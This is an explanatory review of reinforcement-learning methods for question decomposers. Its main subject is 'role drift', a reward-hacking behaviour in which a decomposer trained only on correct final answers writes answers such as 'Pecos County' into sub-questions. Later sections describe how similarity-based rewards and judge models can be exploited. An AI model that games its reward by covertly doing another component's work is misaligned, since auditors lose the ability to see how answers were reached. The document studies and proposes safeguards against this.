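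Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) measured how much a decomposer can drift when training rewards only correct final answers in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*. Their decomposer, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, received a MuSiQue question and the passages needed to answer it. Its instructions were to write two to four sub-questions with placeholders, without copying answers from the passages. A solver with 0.5 billion parameters then answered the sub-questions in order. The team trained the system three times with different random seeds and tested it on 200 questions.

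Average accuracy rose from 24% to 55%. Over the same training, the share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14% to 60%. After the fourth pass through the training questions, that share tripled within a single pass.

One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's last sub-question was "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?" It had found Pecos County in the passages and written the name where a placeholder should have been. Pecos County is the bridge entity and Crockett County is the final answer, so the 60% seems to include intermediate answers as well as final ones. A sub-question that contains the bridge entity saves the solver one step, while one that contains the final answer lets the solver simply copy it.

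Cao and colleagues call this role drift, because the decomposer takes over part of the solver's role. When a decomposer asks about the engineer instead of the architect, the final answer is usually wrong, so a reward for correct answers discourages the mistake. But role drift makes correct answers more common, so the same reward encourages it. The sub-questions are unfaithful in the same way as "What is the capital of Nepal?", and they also no longer divide the work.

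The team then trained the system again with a penalty that held the decomposer to its role. The share of sub-questions containing an answer stayed at 14%, and accuracy rose by only 5.7 points, to 29.7%. They report that 86% of the original gain disappeared, give or take 19 points across the three runs. (The average gains of 31 and 5.7 points give 82%, so the 86% is probably an average of the three runs' percentages.)

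That figure is not a reliable estimate for other systems, because Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a very weak solver, partly to increase the pressure on the decomposer to do its job. In their other experiment, a model was supposed to answer from retrieved passages but learned to rely on its memory. When they made it use the passages, its accuracy fell by only 6.7 points, because it could still improve by reading them better.

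### The Role Anchor penalty

The penalty, called Role Anchor, compares the decomposer's behavior under a role prompt and a neutral prompt. Both instruct it to write a numbered list of sub-questions with placeholders. Only the role prompt forbids writing in answers and gives "What is the population of Nepal?" as a bad example for a question about the country where Everest is. Before training, 13% of sub-questions contained an answer under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one.

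A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. For each possible next token v, the first step measures how much the role prompt changes its probability p:

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

The second step takes the five most likely tokens and subtracts their average u from each one, giving ū(v). Adding the same amount to every u would not change which tokens the role prompt favors, so the penalty should ignore such a shift. The third step computes the same quantity with a frozen copy of the model from before training, and averages the squared difference over the five tokens and all positions in the text:

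L = average of (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))²

Training then maximizes the expected reward minus λL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

As a simplified example, suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and has two candidates for the next token, a placeholder and "Nepal". Before training, the placeholder has a probability of 0.8 under the role prompt and 0.4 under the neutral prompt, while "Nepal" has 0.1 and 0.4. Then u is 0.69 for the placeholder and −1.39 for "Nepal", and subtracting their average gives 1.04 and −1.04. If training makes the model write "Nepal" equally often under both prompts, both values become zero and the penalty is 1.04², or about 1.08.

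The penalty preserves the difference between the prompts, but the behavior can still change. In the example, the role prompt makes the placeholder eight times as likely relative to "Nepal". Suppose training made "Nepal" 80 times as likely as the placeholder under the neutral prompt. If the role prompt's effect stayed the same, "Nepal" would still be ten times as likely as the placeholder under the role prompt, and the penalty would be zero. This did not happen in the experiment, but a builder should count planted answers directly and not rely on a low penalty.

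A stronger penalty reduced planted answers almost steadily, but accuracy was lower at medium strengths than at the highest strength tested, where it reached 35%. If the penalty removed only the benefit of planted answers, accuracy should have kept falling as they became rarer. The penalty may therefore also interfere with useful learning, in which case the 86% overstates how much of the gain came from role drift. The pattern could also be due to chance, since accuracy was 29.7% in the main comparison, which used the same highest strength.

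Role Anchor added about 18% to the training time. It needs a model whose weights the builder can train and whose token probabilities are available under both prompts, so it can't be used on a model available only through a company's interface. The role prompt must also work before training, because Role Anchor preserves that prompt's effect.

Prompts can matter a great deal even without such training. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) examined a planner, an executor and a reviewer working on maths problems. Without role prompts, the planner and executor calculated the same quantities. The division of work depended on a single prohibition in the planner's instructions. One version gave the planner an output form with no field for an answer. A decomposer could use a similar form, though it could still put an answer in the text of a sub-question.

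### Whether a correct answer is enough

One objection is that users want correct answers, and the system with planted answers gave almost twice as many. Cao and colleagues reply that builders also split the work for other reasons. If the decomposer does all the work, several solvers can't share it, a cheaper solver saves little, and an auditor can't tell from the steps how the system reached its answer. They add that the gain may not carry over to new solvers or unfamiliar questions.

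The point about auditing is strong because the sub-question about Pecos County doesn't show where the name came from. The point about new solvers is less certain, because another solver could copy a planted answer just as easily. But a better solver couldn't improve on that answer either, so upgrading the solver would bring little benefit.

If only the answer matters, the builder may not need a solver and could have the 7-billion-parameter model answer directly. The shortcut also depended on having the right passages from the start, and accuracy fell to 5% when the team removed them. In a search system, the decomposer usually writes its first sub-questions before it has any passages, so any names it planted would have to come from memory.

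### Rewarding the steps

Another approach is to reward good sub-questions as well as correct answers. *SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) adds rewards for sub-questions that the search engine can answer and for splits that cover the original question. To measure coverage, they average the sub-questions' embeddings and compare the result with the original question's embedding. They intend this to prevent drift.

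A baseline version of the system used the same decomposition prompt but rewarded only the final answer and the format. With a model of about 3 billion parameters, the full system's additional rewards raised exact-match accuracy from 30.2% to 36.2% on HotpotQA, but only from 9.9% to 10.1% on MuSiQue.

SubSearch multiplies the extra rewards by (1 − answer reward), so they apply only when the final answer is wrong. Petcu and colleagues chose this because simply adding the rewards together penalized attempts that reached the right answer through imperfect sub-questions. But a planted answer also receives the full reward whenever it is correct, so the design can help a model that is failing but does not discourage role drift.

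A similar gap can appear when a system scores the decomposer separately. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decomposer whose reward depends on the solutions that another model produces with its sub-questions. If the reward counts only correct solutions, the decomposer can easily earn it by giving away the answer in the sub-questions. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes separate rewards for the planner and the answering model. With separate rewards, the builder can penalize the planner for planting answers in the plan, but still has to include that penalty.

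### Rebuilding the question from the search

In Cycle-Consistent Search, An and colleagues train an agent without using correct answers at all. They assume that if the search has kept the meaning of the question, another model should be able to work out the question from the search steps. The reward for each attempt takes four steps to compute:

1. The agent searches and writes its final response.
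2. A program deletes the final response and replaces names in the search queries with general labels, such as "person" or "location". It leaves the search results unchanged.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads what remains and writes the question that it infers the user asked. If the results don't support the queries, it has to write "N/A".
4. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original question q and the rebuilt question q̂.

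r = cos(E(q), E(q̂))

If the agent searched for the Burj Khalifa's structural engineer, the rebuilt question would probably be about an engineer too, and the reward should fall. It should also fall if the agent searched only for the population of Chicago, because that search gives no sign that the question was about a tower and its architect. A reward for the final answer would penalize only the search for the engineer.

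The masking is meant to prevent copying. Without it, the agent could paste the user's question into the search box, and Gemini could copy it back even if the results were useless. Final responses often restate the question, so Gemini could copy it from them too. But the mask doesn't cover words such as "architect". If the agent searched for the architect and found only pages about the engineer, the reward would depend on Gemini detecting the mismatch and writing "N/A".

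An and colleagues trained three models and tested them on seven sets of questions, four of them multi-hop. This table compares their reward with two others. Search-R1 rewards correct final answers, and the rubric judge is a language model that scores each attempt against written criteria. The multi-hop rows are averages of the published scores.

| Model and questions | Rebuilt question | Search-R1 | Rubric judge |
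|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, all seven sets | 60.6% | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multi-hop only | 50.3% | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, all seven sets | 63.6% | 64.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, multi-hop only | 53.1% | 54.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, all seven sets | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, multi-hop only | 59.5% | 60.1% | 60.9% |

Training without correct answers did almost as well as training with them, which is useful when there are no reference answers. But on multi-hop questions, where drift matters most, Search-R1 was slightly ahead with all three models. With the largest model, the rubric judge did better than Search-R1 on those questions. The judge's lower overall average comes entirely from TriviaQA, a set of mostly simple questions, where it scored 55.6% against 89.6% for the rebuilt question.

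The advantage was larger on research tasks that require a long report. On the ResearchRubrics test, agents trained to make the question recoverable scored 14% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than agents trained with Search-R1. This makes sense because a reward for short correct answers gives little guidance on writing a report.

To test the masking, An and colleagues changed what Gemini could read when it rebuilt the question. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

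| What Gemini could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Masked queries and search results | 60.6% |
| Search results only | 58.4% |
| Unmasked queries and search results | 54.5% |
| Unmasked queries, search results and final response | 56.1% |

Masking the names raised accuracy by 6.1 points. The case for removing the final response is weaker, because adding it to the unmasked queries raised accuracy by 1.6 points. The table has no result for masked queries with the final response, so it doesn't show whether removing the response helps once the names are masked.

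Removing the response also means that the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In one high-reward example, the user asked which scientist lived longer, George Adomian or Edward Keonjian. The agent found that Keonjian lived from 1909 to 1999 and Adomian from 1922 to 1996. It would have earned the same reward if it had then incorrectly answered Adomian.

Cosine similarity can also miss changes in meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models on sentences edited to change their meaning. The models missed about 21% of role swaps, such as "Plato taught Socrates" for "Socrates taught Plato", and about 29% of negations.

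Shared wording makes such errors harder to detect. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared reversed statements, which kept most of the original words, with faithful rewrites, which kept few. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal's embedding was closer to the original's than the faithful rewrite's was. When the tests accounted for word overlap, the reversal was usually further away. Embeddings therefore reflect reversed meanings, but a difference in wording can have a larger effect. A rebuilt question about the Burj Khalifa's engineer could thus score higher than a correct one that asks how many people live in "the city where the tower's designer was born".

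One step in the training method amplifies small differences in reward. The agent makes five attempts at each question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four faithful attempts score 0.95 and a drifted one scores 0.92, the drifted attempt ends up at −2, the same as if it had scored 0.50. This helps when the faithful attempts get nearly equal scores, but otherwise it also magnifies meaningless differences in wording.

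### Learning from example decompositions

A decomposer can also learn by imitating good decompositions, without any reward for answers. Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, found that such a decomposer can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of question. They trained a separate copy of Flan-T5-large on reference decompositions from each of three datasets, then tested each copy on all three. The table shows how often each copy reproduced the reference decomposition exactly.

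| Trained on | Tested on BREAK | Tested on MuSiQue | Tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK | 18.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MuSiQue | 0.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.0% | 1.1% | 87.4% |

The zeros can't be read as a drift rate, because a faithful decomposition in the wrong style would also score zero. BREAK writes its steps as commands such as "return the city that #1 is based in", while MuSiQue uses ordinary questions. Style alone may not explain the failure, though, since a measure of how much editing the structure would need also got worse, roughly doubling on MuSiQue for the model trained on BREAK.

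Collecting human decompositions for every new kind of question would be expensive. Han and Gardent instead had four small models, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, write a decomposition for each question using five worked examples. The same models then ranked the results, and a voting system chose the winner by eliminating the least popular candidate and transferring its votes. Han and Gardent showed the models how to rank using examples of known quality, which they made by having GPT-4o add errors to good decompositions.

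They used the winning decompositions to train two of the small models. To test the results, another model answered the sub-questions using the supporting passages. These are the F1 scores of its answers when Llama 3.1 8B was the solver:

| Decomposer and its training | BREAK | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, worked examples only | 61.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the other dataset | 64.5 | 58.4 |
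| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same dataset | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, worked examples only | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the other dataset | 63.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the same dataset | 63.6 | 60.9 |

When Llama was trained on the same kind of question, its decompositions scored close to GPT-4o's, which scored 65.8 on BREAK and 63.8 on MuSiQue. Llama beat the Flan-T5 model by almost 5 points on MuSiQue, even though Flan-T5's decompositions were closer to the human references.

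A model trained with this method can still do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of questions. After training on BREAK, Qwen did 7 points worse on MuSiQue than it had with no training. Han and Gardent attribute such losses to BREAK's restricted vocabulary. The method's main advantage is that a builder needs only five new examples to repeat it for a new kind of question.

It also reduces the models' incentive to plant answers, because they write and rank decompositions without seeing any passages, and no reward depends on the final answer. The models could still agree on a bad decomposition, and adding voters doesn't necessarily help. Replacing the four ranking models with weaker ones led to worse choices, and adding the weaker models to the original four brought no clear improvement.

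Tests on unfamiliar questions can also show the value of a reward that seems useless in ordinary tests. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to check claims by asking and answering questions about a document. One reward tests whether each question is needed. A judge gives one verdict on the claim using all the answers and another with one answer left out. The question behind the missing answer earns the most if leaving that answer out makes a correct verdict wrong, and loses points if it makes a wrong verdict correct.

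Removing this reward lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on nine familiar datasets but by 4.8 points on two unfamiliar ones. Having the judge rate each question's relevance didn't work, because it scored nearly all questions at about 0.9, including ones that led to a wrong verdict.

### What to log during training

Judged by accuracy alone, Cao and colleagues' decomposer would have looked like a success. A builder should also record the share of sub-questions that contain an answer, separately for final answers and bridge entities. Names the user mentioned should be excluded, since they belong in the sub-questions. The share can triple in one pass through the data, so it's worth measuring it several times per pass and saving a copy of the model each time.

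A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the facts after the decomposer has written its sub-questions. The builder can edit the passages so that Imperial is in a different county, then run the solver. If the sub-questions use placeholders, the answer should change to a neighbor of the new county, but if the decomposer has written "Pecos County" into the last step, the answer will stay the same.

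Other measurements help locate a problem:

- Each part of the reward, recorded separately. Qian and colleagues describe a failed training run in which the model kept to the required format while its reasoning had nothing to do with the sub-questions it had planned.
- Accuracy with a second solver that took no part in the training. If a much stronger solver makes no difference, the decomposer may be doing the solver's work.
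- Accuracy on a kind of question that isn't in the training data.
- The number of sub-questions per question. A sudden fall may mean that the decomposer has started to skip steps.
- For Cycle-Consistent Search, the share of attempts that Gemini marks "N/A", and the accuracy of the final answers, which the reward ignores.

People should also read the decompositions of the same 50 or so questions at each checkpoint, using a checklist for constraints, order and answer type. Training shouldn't use these questions or the readers' verdicts. If a judge model supplies part of the reward, the readers should include some decompositions it scored highly, because training can teach the decomposer to exploit the judge's mistakes.
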